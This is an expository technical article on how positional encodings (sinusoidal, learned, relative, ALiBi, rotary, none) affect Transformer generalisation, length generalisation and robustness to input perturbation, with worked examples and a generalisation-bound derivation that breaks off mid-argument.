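# Positional encodings in Transformers: their effect on generalisation and on vulnerability to input perturbation

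## What position information does in a Transformer, and how generalisation and robustness are measured

A Transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Nearly all large language models are Transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, so word order was built into the computation. A Transformer processes all the words at once. This makes training faster, but the network's central operation, attention, does not by itself account for word order. Most Transformers therefore include a positional encoding, which is any method of giving the network the position of each element in its input.

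The encoding also affects how well a model performs on unfamiliar, longer or deliberately altered inputs, but the evidence is mixed. He and Xing (2025), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, derived a bound on the difference between a small Transformer's performance on new data and on its training data. The bound is larger with a trainable encoding than without one, by a margin that grows under attack. In some experiments, however, models were less robust without an encoding. Whether these results conflict depends on what each study measured.

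### Attention without an encoding

A Transformer first splits its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. In an attention layer, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function exponentiates a token's scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The layer's output for that token is the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

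Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. A layer runs several such operations, or heads, in parallel (eight in the original design). A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

This formula does not use a token's position index, the number of its place in the input. Suppose that in the sentence "dog bites man", the query of "bites" has scores of 2, 0 and 1 with the keys of "dog", "bites" and "man". The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. In "man bites dog", the same three embeddings produce the same queries, keys and values, and therefore the same scores and weights. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the output for "bites" is identical in both sentences. The output for "dog" is also identical, but it moves from the first row to the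 third.

Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a short proof. Let P be a matrix that reorders the rows of the input X. Replacing X with PX turns Q, K and V into PQ, PK and PV, so the score matrix S becomes PSPᵀ. The softmax works row by row, so the weight matrix A becomes PAPᵀ. Multiplying by the new values gives PAPᵀPV. Because PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PAV, which is the old output with its rows reordered.

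Adding layers does not help, because each layer passes a reordered input on to the next. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) concludes by induction that a Transformer with no position signal cannot solve any task whose expected loss differs between a sequence and a reordering of it. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in blanked-out words from the context on both sides. Perplexity was 147.18 without any encoding and 4.06 with a learned one, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens.

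### The causal mask as a source of order

Models that generate text predict each token from the earlier ones only. During training, a causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The mask breaks the symmetry of the previous example, because the output for "bites" now combines the values of "dog" and "bites" in "dog bites man" but those of "man" and "bites" in "man bites dog".

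Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, proved that masked attention is not permutation equivariant, because some reorderings bring a previously hidden token into the sum. They also tested how well the mask can replace a positional encoding. Their translation model scored 34.71 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Removing the encoding from the masked attention alone lowered the score only to 34.49, while removing it everywhere lowered it to 14.47. The first result overstates how well the mask replaces an encoding, since position information could still enter through the attention that links the output to the source sentence. In next-word prediction, where the model has only masked attention, removing the encoding raised perplexity from 24.28 to 30.92.

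The difference shrinks at larger scale. Haviv and colleagues trained causal models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same text. The model without a positional encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a learned encoding, 12.93 for a fixed sinusoidal one, and 12.51 for ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

A causal mask can supply each token's position as well as an asymmetry between tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) constructs weights that do this in one layer. The input begins with a special start token. One attention head gives every token the same key, so all its scores are equal, and the token in place t puts weight 1/t on each of the t tokens available to it. If the start token has the value 1 and all others have 0, the head's output is exactly 1/t.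 Counting the start token as the first, "dog" receives 1/2, "bites" 1/3 and "man" 1/4, and the feed-forward network can convert these fractions into positions.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Haviv and colleagues found separate evidence that trained models do hold position information. They trained small classifiers to predict each token's position from the internal vectors of their model without a positional encoding. By the middle layers, the classifiers were about as accurate as on a model with a learned encoding, though less precise for tokens further into the text. Shuffling the tokens before a chosen word raised the model's average loss on that word from about 4 to about 11, so its predictions depend heavily on order, though not necessarily on exact positions.

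Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, identified another way these models might obtain position information. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same predecessors, so their output vectors are more alike than those of distant tokens. In the raw embeddings, of two tokens, the one nearer to a given token was also more similar to it about half the time, as expected by chance. After one masked layer, this rose to at least 80%, even in untrained networks with ordinary starting weights.

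The signal from the mask weakens at later positions, however, because the step from 1/500 to 1/501 is much harder to detect than the step from 1/2 to 1/3. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found the same pattern in models that do have an encoding. Their three models use rotary encoding, which is meant to make attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens. A signal of absolute position still appears, partly because the softmax sums over more terms for later tokens. By removing the mask from the trained models, they attributed 49% to 80% of this signal at the first five positions to the mask. After about 25 tokens, the whole signal was small.

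Other results also suggest that the mask is only a partial substitute for a positional encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on data in which the relevant item tended to appear at particular positions. Models with a sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned preferences for both the beginning and the end of the sequence, while those with only the mask learned a preference only for the beginning. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single head without an encoding cannot reliably concentrate its attention on the current or the previous token, since repeated tokens have identical keys, although several heads together may still be able to.

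An experiment that removes the encoding therefore leaves an unmasked model with no information about order, while a causal model still has the weaker signal from the mask.

### Test error, generalisation gap and length generalisation

Training error is a model's error on the data used to fit it, and test error is its error on unseen data from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. He and Xing define it as the true risk, the expected loss over the whole data distribution, minus the empirical risk, the average loss over the training sample. Their theorem puts an upper bound on the gap for any model in a given class, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs.

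A model can have a larger generalisation gap than another and still have a lower test error. Suppose a model without a positional encoding has a training error of 20% and a test error of 22%, and adding an encoding lowers these to 5% and 10%. The gap grows from 2 to 5 percentage points, but the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes on new data. Test error is the sum of training error and the gap, so the gap alone is not enough to tell which model is better.

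This matters for in-context regression, the task that He and Xing analyse. The model receives example pairs of inputs and outputs in its prompt and predicts the output for a new input without any change to its weights. He and Xing point out that the order of the examples doesn't affect the correct answer. The encoding adds parameters but no useful information about order, so the task shows the encoding's drawbacks without its main benefit. The balance can be quite different in language, where order carries meaning.

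Length generalisation means staying accurate on inputs longer than any seen in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models on tasks such as copying, addition and sorting with lengths of up to 20 and tested them on lengths of up to 40. Most models were perfect or nearly perfect on unseen examples of lengths seen in training, and large differences between encodings appeared only at lengths above 20. A small generalisation gap is therefore not evidence of length generalisation, because it compares performance on the training data with performance on new data from the same distribution, which doesn't include longer inputs.

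### Corruption and attack

Accuracy under natural corruption is measured on inputs degraded by problems such as sensor noise, blur or typing errors, which occur independently of the model. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input chosen to raise the model's error, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs perturbed this way. For regression, He and Xing define the adversarial loss as the largest squared error over all altered prompts within a distance ε of the original, where ε is called the perturbation budget.

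Finding the exact worst case is usually infeasible, so experimenters search for a bad one. A gradient-based attack calculates how the model's loss changes with each number in the input, then shifts the input to raise the loss while staying within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in one step by adding or subtracting ε from every number. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the input to the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside.

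Measured robustness depends on the attack used. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal, and reports that an iterative version with the same budget does better. A model that withstands FGSM may still fail against PGD, and any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible perturbation.

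Good accuracy under natural corruption, such as random noise, does not imply good robust accuracy, because an attack of the same size can do far more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Each image has 784 pixels, so if every weight in the classifier has size m, an attack that pushes each pixel in the harmful direction moves the output by 0.25 × 784 × m, or 196m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 7m. Training on noise also gives little protection. For a larger network, it lowered the error rate under FGSM only from 89.4% to 86.2%, whereas training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%.

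### Four kinds of input change

For positional encodings it also matters which part of the input changes.

| Change | Applied to "dog bites man" | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Altered content | "dog bites mat" | Position indices and length |
| Altered position indices | The same words, numbered 101, 102, 103 instead of 1, 2, 3 | Tokens and their order |
| Altered order | "man bites dog", still numbered 1, 2, 3 | The set of tokens and the set of indices |
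| Altered length | The sentence continues past the longest training input | The opening tokens and their indices |

Most corruptions and gradient-based attacks alter content. For instance, the attack He and Xing study changes the numerical inputs in the prompt but not the example outputs, their order or the prompt's length.

Changing the order of tokens can affect a model differently from changing their position indices. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested a process reward model, which scores steps of reasoning, built on a language model with rotary encoding. When the text was reversed, the model separated good reasoning from bad no better than chance. The tokens had moved but the indices had stayed in place, so the distance between any two tokens kept its size but changed its sign, and each token could attend only to itself and the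 tokens that had originally followed it. Adding 100 to every index would have left the size and sign of every distance unchanged.

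## How absolute, relative and rotary encodings work

Adding 100 to every position index changes the attention scores under some encodings but not others, depending on where the encoding enters the calculation. An absolute encoding adds a vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. A relative encoding adds a term to each attention score. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys before the model takes their dot products. In the formulas here, m is the position index of the query token and n is that of the key token. The formulas omit the division by √d, which does not affect the argument.

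### Absolute vectors

Vaswani and colleagues computed their position vectors from a fixed formula. For embeddings of length d, the vector consists of d/2 pairs of numbers. At position index p, pair number i (counting from 0) is

sin(p / 10000^(2i/d)), cos(p / 10000^(2i/d))

Each sine-cosine pair in the position vector behaves like a clock hand that turns at a constant speed as the position p increases. The fastest hand completes a turn about every 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes nearly 63,000. The model adds the position vector to the token's embedding once, before the first layer. Later layers still receive the position information because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. This sinusoidal encoding has no parameters to train.

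Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines because the vector for position p + k is a linear function of the vector for position p. If ω is the speed of one hand, then

sin(ω(p + k)) = sin(ωp) cos(ωk) + cos(ωp) sin(ωk)

and the multipliers cos(ωk) and sin(ωk) depend only on the offset k. They expected this to help the model learn to attend by relative position, and perhaps to handle inputs longer than those in training. The formula does produce a vector for any index, but the network has had no practice with vectors from beyond its longest training input. In language modelling, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, found that performance stopped improving within a few dozen tokens of that limit.

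A learned absolute encoding replaces the formula with a table that holds one trainable vector per position. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used one in a language model that reads the context on both sides of each word. The input to its first layer is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts. *StructBERT* (2019), a later model with the same input format, supports inputs of up to 512 tokens. At the size of the smaller BERT model, a table of that length has 512 × 768 = 393,216 parameters, about 0.4% of the model's 110 million. At the size of the larger one, it has 512 × 1,024 = 524,288, about 0.2% of 340 million.

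Training adjusts each row of a learned position table using only the tokens at that position. A table with 512 rows has none for position 513, so the model cannot process a token there unless someone extends the table. Within the trained range, learned and sinusoidal vectors can perform similarly. Vaswani and colleagues tried both in their translation model and got nearly identical results.

### What an added vector does to the attention score

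Let c be a token's embedding and p its position vector. The query is then W_Q(c_m + p_m) and the key is W_K(c_n + p_n), where W_Q and W_K are the learned matrices. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, expand the dot product of the two into four terms:

(W_Q c_m)·(W_K c_n) + (W_Q c_m)·(W_K p_n) + (W_Q p_m)·(W_K c_n) + (W_Q p_m)·(W_K p_n)

The content–content term compares the two words regardless of position. The content–position term lets a particular word attend more to a particular position, such as the start of the input. The position–content term lets a position attend more to a particular word, and the position–position term depends only on the two positions. This division is exact only in the first layer, because the vectors passed to later layers already mix content and position.

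Only the content–content term is sure to stay the same when both indices shift. Suppose "man" has the embedding (1, 0) and supplies the query, while "dog" has the embedding (2, 1) and supplies the key. Suppose also that W_Q and W_K leave their inputs unchanged. In "dog bites man", "man" has index 3 and "dog" has index 1. Suppose training produced the position vectors (0.5, −1) for index 1, (0.5, 1) for index 3, (0, 1) for index 101 and (−0.5, 0) for index 103.

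| Term | Indices 3 and 1 | Indices 103 and 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Content–content | 2 | 2 |
| Content–position | 0.5 | 0 |
| Position–content | 2 | −1 |
| Position–position | −0.75 | 0 |
| Total score | 3.75 | 1 |

The score falls from 3.75 in the first column to 1 in the second, although the words and the distance between them are the same. Training may bring such scores closer together, since similar phrases occur at many positions in ordinary text, but the design does not require this because the four position vectors are separate parameters.

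Sinusoidal vectors come closer to shift invariance, the property that adding the same number to both indices leaves the score unchanged. The dot product of two raw sinusoidal vectors is the sum of cos(ω(m − n)) over all the pairs, which depends only on the distance. The model compares the vectors only after multiplying them by W_Q and W_K, however. If those matrices keep just the sine from one pair, the position–position term becomes

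sin(ωm) sin(ωn) = ½[cos(ω(m − n)) − cos(ω(m + n))]

The last part depends on m + n, so it changes when both indices move. The two mixed terms each contain one index and can also change. A model with sinusoidal vectors can therefore learn to rely on distance or on absolute position.

### Terms that depend on distance

A relative encoding makes the position term depend on n − m alone, which guarantees shift invariance. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, learned a vector a for each distance and added it to the key. If x_m and x_n are the layer's input vectors for the two tokens, the score becomes

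(W_Q x_m)·(W_K x_n + a_(n−m))

"Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations" (Shaw et al., 2018) describes a model that learns a separate vector for each distance from −k to k. Larger distances share the vector at the nearer end, so a distance the model never saw in training still gets a trained vector. The model adds one set of these vectors to the keys and another to the values. The paper's smaller translation model used k = 16 and vectors of length 64, so each head had 33 × 64 = 2,112 parameters for the keys and as many again for the values. With eight heads in each of six layers, the encoder (the half of the network that reads the source sentence) had about 203,000 such parameters.

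Shaw and colleagues also varied k. With k = 0 the model scored 12.5 BLEU, exactly as it did with no relative vectors. This follows from the formula, because a single vector for every distance adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and the softmax cancels it. Setting k = 1 raised the score to 25.5, and every larger value up to 256 gave 25.8 or 25.9. The model thus gained nearly the whole benefit from distinguishing the tokens on the left, the token itself and the tokens on the right. Shaw and colleagues suggest one likely reason, which is that several layers together can pass on precise distances that a single layer cannot represent. Leaving the position vectors out of the values made no difference to the score.

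Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, simplified the idea for their model T5, which adds a single learned number to the score for each distance instead of using a vector. The distances fall into 32 buckets that widen up to a distance of 128, and all longer distances share one bucket. Each head has its own 32 numbers, which all layers share, so 12 heads need only 384 parameters. A single T5 layer cannot distinguish a distance of 200 from one of 2,000, although later layers can combine shorter steps. Despite the small parameter count, Press and colleagues found training at least twice as slow as with sinusoidal vectors, though they also cite a test on other hardware and software in which the slowdown was only 8.7%.

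ALiBi, the method that Press and colleagues proposed, has no learned position parameters. For causal models, in which n never exceeds m, the score is

q_m·k_n − s(m − n)

where q and k are the query and key and s is a slope fixed before training. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the steepest head, a token 10 places back loses 5 points of score, which multiplies its weight before normalisation by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. In the shallowest head the same token loses only 0.04 points and keeps 96% of its weight. At distances longer than any in training, the penalty simply continues along the same line. Press and colleagues also tried making the slopes trainable, but those models did not do well on longer inputs.

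In T5 and ALiBi, a given distance between two words changes their attention score by the same amount whatever the words are. With Shaw and colleagues' vectors, the change also depends on the query, because the score includes the dot product of the query and the distance vector.

### Rotary encoding

Su and colleagues began from the requirement that the dot product of a query and a key should depend on the two tokens and on the distance between them, but on nothing else about position. For vectors of two numbers, their solution is to rotate the query by the angle mθ and the key by nθ, where θ is a fixed constant. A rotation by an angle φ turns the vector (x₁, x₂) into

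(x₁ cos φ − x₂ sin φ, x₁ sin φ + x₂ cos φ)

Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the query at position m by an angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ. The rotations keep the vectors' lengths the same and change the angle between them by (n − m)θ. Since the dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them, the positions affect it only through their offset, n − m.

Take the query (1, 0) for "man" and the key (2, 1) for "dog", and let θ be 30 degrees.

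1. In "dog bites man", "man" has index 3, so its query turns by 90 degrees and becomes (0, 1).
2. "Dog" has index 1, so its key turns by 30 degrees and becomes approximately (1.232, 1.866).
3. The score is 0 × 1.232 + 1 × 1.866 = 1.866.
4. Now add 100 to both indices. The query turns by 103 × 30 = 3,090 degrees, which is eight full turns and 210 degrees, and becomes (−0.866, −0.5).
5. The key turns by 101 × 30 = 3,030 degrees, which is eight full turns and 150 degrees, and becomes (−2.232, 0.134).
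6. The score is (−0.866) × (−2.232) + (−0.5) × 0.134 = 1.933 − 0.067 = 1.866, as before.

Both vectors have changed, but the angle between them has not. Swapping the two indices does change the score. With "man" at index 1 and "dog" at index 3, the query is (0.866, 0.5), the key is (−1, 2) and the score is only 0.134. The score under rotary encoding therefore depends on which token comes first as well as how far apart the two are.

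For longer vectors, the model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. Su and colleagues used the same range of speeds as the sinusoidal encoding. In a head of length 64, the fastest of the 32 pairs turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token. The slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn. Every layer rotates its queries and keys but not its values, and the rotation needs no trained parameters.

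The guarantee extends from one score to the whole model. If every score in the first layer stays the same, so do the attention weights. The values do not depend on absolute indices, so the layer's output also stays the same, and the second layer starts from identical vectors. The same argument applies to each later layer, so numbering an input from 101 instead of 1 leaves the final output unchanged, apart from rounding errors. This reasoning also covers the relative encodings of Shaw and colleagues, T5 and ALiBi. A causal mask can still reveal how many tokens came before, because renumbering does not change that count.

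Under these schemes, a model can handle positions it never saw in training as long as the distances between tokens are familiar. A model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens can read 100 tokens numbered from 5,001 exactly as it would read them numbered from 1. An input of 5,100 tokens, however, contains distances that never occurred in training. In a head of length 64, the slowest pair turned by at most 16 degrees between any two tokens during training. On the longer input it turns by up to 39 degrees, and the model has not learned to interpret the larger angles.

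Su and colleagues also describe a long-term decay, in which the dot product shrinks as the distance grows. They derive an upper bound on the size of the dot product that falls with distance, but an individual score can still rise. In the example, "dog" would score 2 from the same place as the query and 2.232 from one place back, and it scores 1.866 from its actual position two places back. Twelve places back, the rotation completes a full turn and the score is 2 again. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the general formula. The position that RoPE favours depends on the content of the query and key as well as on distance, so it need not be the most recent one.

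*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* proves that a single rotary head can learn to concentrate almost all its attention on the current or the previous token, which a single head without an encoding cannot do. It also shows such heads in Gemma 7B, an open-weight language model from Google. The fastest-rotating pairs make these heads possible because only they turn far enough in one step to separate neighbouring tokens clearly.

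Some variants learn the rotations. In text, this preserves shift invariance as long as the angle stays proportional to the index, because the two rotations still differ by an amount that depends only on n − m. In images, which have two coordinates, shift invariance can fail. *ComRoPE* (2025) represents each coordinate by a trainable matrix that determines the rotation. It proves that the result depends only on relative position if and only if these matrices commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order. Matrices trained without constraints rarely commute, so *ComRoPE* restricts them to forms that always do.

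### Addition and multiplication compared

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, place all these schemes in one framework. In an additive encoding, the score is the sum of the four terms above and, for T5 and ALiBi, a separate bias that depends on distance. In rotary encoding, a factor that depends on distance multiplies the content term. For each pair of numbers, the contribution to the score is

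(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos((n − m)θ) + (q₂k₁ − q₁k₂) sin((n − m)θ)

The two brackets depend only on content, and the cosine and sine depend only on distance. The effect of a move therefore varies with the words. Moving "dog" from one position back to two positions back lowers its score from 2.23 to 1.87, while the same move lowers the score of a word with the key (2, −1) from 1.23 to 0.13. Under ALiBi with a slope of 1/2, the move lowers every word's score by exactly 0.5.

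The framework assumes that the position–position term of an absolute encoding depends only on distance. As shown above, learned position vectors and projections need not satisfy this assumption, which Gu and colleagues describe as a working hypothesis. It is a reasonable idealisation of how such models might use position, but absolute encodings, unlike relative ones, do not guarantee that it holds.

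To test whether multiplication matters in practice, Gu and colleagues trained six-layer causal models on two artificial tasks. The first was to identify the distance between two trigger words in a random sequence. RoPE reached 92.6% accuracy, while the model without an encoding reached 3.5%. Absolute vectors came second, ALiBi did poorly and the T5 bias failed altogether. The second task was to count trigger words wherever they appeared, so position was irrelevant. RoPE scored 69.4% on this task, while the model without an encoding scored 77.7%.

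The first result supports the view that tasks combining word identity with distance benefit from an encoding in which the two interact. It does not show that the interaction must be multiplicative, because Gu and colleagues did not test Shaw and colleagues' relative vectors, which are additive but also let the effect of distance depend on the query.

They also found that the rotary model handled position mostly in a single first-layer head. Disabling that head lowered accuracy on the distance task by about 60%, whereas disabling any other head had almost no effect. When they applied RoPE to only one or two heads and left the rest without an encoding, accuracy stayed close to its best level, so most heads did not need position information for a task this simple.

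### Causal models without an encoding

A model with no positional encoding (NoPE) adds no parameters and doesn't use position indices, so renumbering the tokens cannot affect it. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that once the first layer has recovered each token's position t from the fraction 1/t that the causal mask supplies, later layers can produce attention scores with a separate term for distance. For example, if the query at position m has entries −m and 1, and the key at position n has matching entries 1 and n, their dot product includes n − m, which acts as a linear penalty on distance like ALiBi's.

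Kazemnejad and colleagues found that trained models without a positional encoding had attention patterns most similar to those of models with T5's relative bias, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. This is indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, since two models can distribute their attention similarly for different reasons. *Behind RoPE* (2025) simulated a causal Transformer with no parameters and still obtained attention patterns that varied with position. These patterns differed in kind from those of conventional absolute and relative encodings.

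A model without a positional encoding has no unseen indices, but a longer input still produces values of 1/t smaller than any in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that access to 1/t is weaker than the access absolute vectors can provide. For example, a sinusoidal or learned vector can mark every tenth position directly, whereas a model without an encoding would have to compute this from increasingly similar fractions.

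### Properties of the schemes and their use in released models

| Scheme | Trained position parameters | Shift-invariant scores | Beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | None | Not guaranteed | The formula gives a vector unfamiliar to the network |
| Learned absolute | One vector per position (393,216 numbers for 512 positions of length 768) | Not guaranteed | No vector exists |
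| Shaw and colleagues | 2(2k + 1) vectors per head (4,224 numbers with k = 16 and length 64) | Yes | Distances above k share a trained vector |
| T5 bias | 32 numbers per head, shared by all layers | Yes | Distances above 128 share a trained number |
| ALiBi | None | Yes | The penalty keeps growing linearly |
| RoPE | None | Yes | Familiar distances work as before; longer ones produce new angles |
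| NoPE with a causal mask | None | Indices have no effect | The signal from the mask becomes fainter |

Trainability and shift invariance are separate properties. The T5 bias is trainable and shift-invariant, while the sinusoidal encoding has no trainable parameters and does not guarantee shift invariance.

Among earlier large language models, GPT-3 and OPT used learned absolute vectors, BLOOM used ALiBi, and PaLM and LLaMA used rotary encoding (Kazemnejad and colleagues). Rotary encoding has since become standard, and *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the default choices for current mainstream language models.

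Rotary models differ in how fast the pairs turn. A constant in the formula sets the range of speeds. It was originally 10,000, and Li and colleagues treat both 10,000 and 500,000 as mainstream values. In a head of length 64, the slowest pair takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a full turn with the smaller constant and about 2.1 million with the larger. Shift invariance holds for either value because the query and key rotate at the same speeds.

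Models also differ in how much of each query and key they rotate. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compares Llama models, which rotate every pair, with the older Pythia-410m, which rotates a quarter of each head. Pythia's heads have length 64, so 16 numbers are rotated and the other 48 contribute an ordinary dot product that does not depend on position. The total score is the sum of these two parts. Neither part changes when both indices shift by the same amount, so the score still depends on relative rather than absolute position.

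The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 also mixes the two within each head. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) joins a section without position information to a rotary section, each with its own learned matrices. When Gu and colleagues used this design in their small models, the models no longer depended on any single head. Accuracy was 88.3% on the distance task, slightly below full RoPE, and 97.4% on the counting task, far above it. The counting accuracy was also almost 20 points higher than with no encoding, although position was irrelevant to the task. Mixing rotary and unrotated sections cannot by itself explain that advantage, so other features of the design probably contributed.

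## Why trainable positional encodings can widen the generalisation gap

The extra parameters of a learned encoding give a model more ways to fit its training data, including ways that fail on new data. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS), He and Xing turned this intuition into a mathematical bound. The bound uses Rademacher complexity and covering numbers, which both measure how flexible a class of models is.

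### Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Given m inputs x₁, …, x_m, toss a fair coin for each one to choose a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, then find the function whose outputs agree best with these signs. The average of this best agreement over all coin tosses is

Rad(F) = (1/m) E[max Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)]

where the maximum runs over all functions f in the class F. A class with only one function has a complexity of zero, because agreement and disagreement cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of outputs between −1 and 1 has a complexity of 1.

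A positional encoding can raise Rademacher complexity by letting a model distinguish the order of its inputs. For example, suppose two prompts contain the same examples in opposite orders, and a model's outputs lie between −1 and 1. A model that cannot detect order must give both prompts the same output. It can match the two random signs when they are equal, which happens half the time, but its two contributions cancel when the signs differ, so its complexity is 1/2. A model that can distinguish the two orders can match every pattern of signs, so its complexity is 1.

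A standard theorem connects this measure to the generalisation gap. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, state it for a loss of size at most c. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, every model in the class satisfies

gap ≤ 2 Rad(losses) + 4c √(2 log(4/δ) / m)

where Rad(losses) is the complexity of the class of loss functions that the models produce. Because the bound covers every model in the class, including the worst, it can be far above the gap of the model that training actually finds.

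Covering numbers make the complexity of an infinite class easier to calculate. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class lies within a distance ε of one of them. The same idea applies to sets of points. Five points cover the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.1, and a grid of 5^D points covers a D-dimensional cube to within 0.1 in each coordinate. The logarithm of the covering number thus grows in proportion to D, which is how the number of parameters enters many bounds. Dudley's integral converts covering numbers into a bound on complexity:

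Rad(F) ≤ (constant / √m) ∫ √(log N(ε)) dε

The integral runs from zero to the diameter of the class, the largest distance between any two of its functions.

Trauger and Tewari distinguish parameter-counting bounds, where the number of parameters is outside the logarithm and the size of the weights is inside it, from norm-based bounds, where the positions are reversed. A norm-based bound can therefore stay informative for a network with many parameters, as long as the weights are small. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier norm-based bound that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Trauger and Tewari removed the dependence on length. They considered a length-independent bound more natural because a Transformer's parameter count does not depend on input length. A learned position table is an exception,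 since it needs another row for each additional position.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that shrink faster with the number of training examples n, at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n. They bound excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model performs on new data than the best available model. The paper analyses a Transformer with no separate positional term. Other analyses include the encoding in a limit on the size of the input. If no token embedding is longer than B and no position vector is longer than B_P, their sum is no longer than B + B_P. He and Xing wanted a separate term for how much training the encoding adds to the bound.

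### The bound without an encoding

In He and Xing's version of in-context regression, each prompt has its own hidden vector μ of d weights. The entries of μ are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and the entries of the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1. The output for an input x is μ·x, with no noise. Each prompt contains t example pairs, followed by the query x_q. Ordinary least squares solves this task perfectly once t reaches d.

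The model is a Transformer with one layer and one head. It stacks the t examples and the query as the rows of a matrix X, with a zero in place of the unknown output, and computes

H = XW_in + P

where W_in turns each row into an embedding and P is the trainable positional encoding, with one row per position. Attention then combines the rows of H, and the model reads its prediction from the query's row. Without P, reordering the examples cannot change the prediction, even with a causal mask, because the query comes last and there is only one layer.

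He and Xing first derive a bound for the model without P, in four steps.

1. They limit the size of the value and output matrices and the slope of the activation function. These parts can multiply the complexity by at most a constant, which leaves W_in and W_QK, the product of the query and key matrices. For an embedding width of d_m, they count D = d·d_m + d_m² parameters here.
2. They assume that moving the parameters by some distance changes the predictions by at most L_f times that distance. A cover of the parameter region then gives a cover of the class of functions. If the region has diameter D_t, the logarithm of its covering number is at most D log(3D_t/ε).
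3. Dudley's integral turns this into a complexity of about L_f √D · D_t √(log(1/D_t)) / √m, where m is now the number of training prompts.
4. They approximate the model's prediction for the query by w·x_q, where w is an effective weight vector that depends on the prompt. They assume that w lies in an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. Each additional example narrows the ellipsoid, whose width falls roughly as √(r/t), where r is a constant. They further assume that two sets of parameters can be far apart only if their effective weights are too, so that D_t shrinks at the same rate.

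The resulting bound, up to a constant factor, is

Rad(without P) ≲ L_f √(rD log(t/r)) / √(mt)

The bound falls as the length and number of prompts increase. In Trauger and Tewari's terms, it is a parameter-counting bound because √D appears outside the logarithm.

### The extra term for a trainable encoding

To add P, He and Xing write any model with the encoding as a model without it plus a difference, which they call the bias function. The Rademacher complexity of a sum of two classes is at most the sum of their complexities, so

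Rad(with P) ≤ Rad(without P) + Rad(bias)

They then assume that the encoding changes the effective weight vector by some Δw of length at most C_PE, and keep only the linear part of the difference, Δw·x_q, which makes the second complexity easy to calculate. For a given set of random signs, the best-matching Δw points in the direction of the sum of the signed queries, Σ σⱼxⱼ. Its match with the signs is C_PE times the length of that sum, divided by m.

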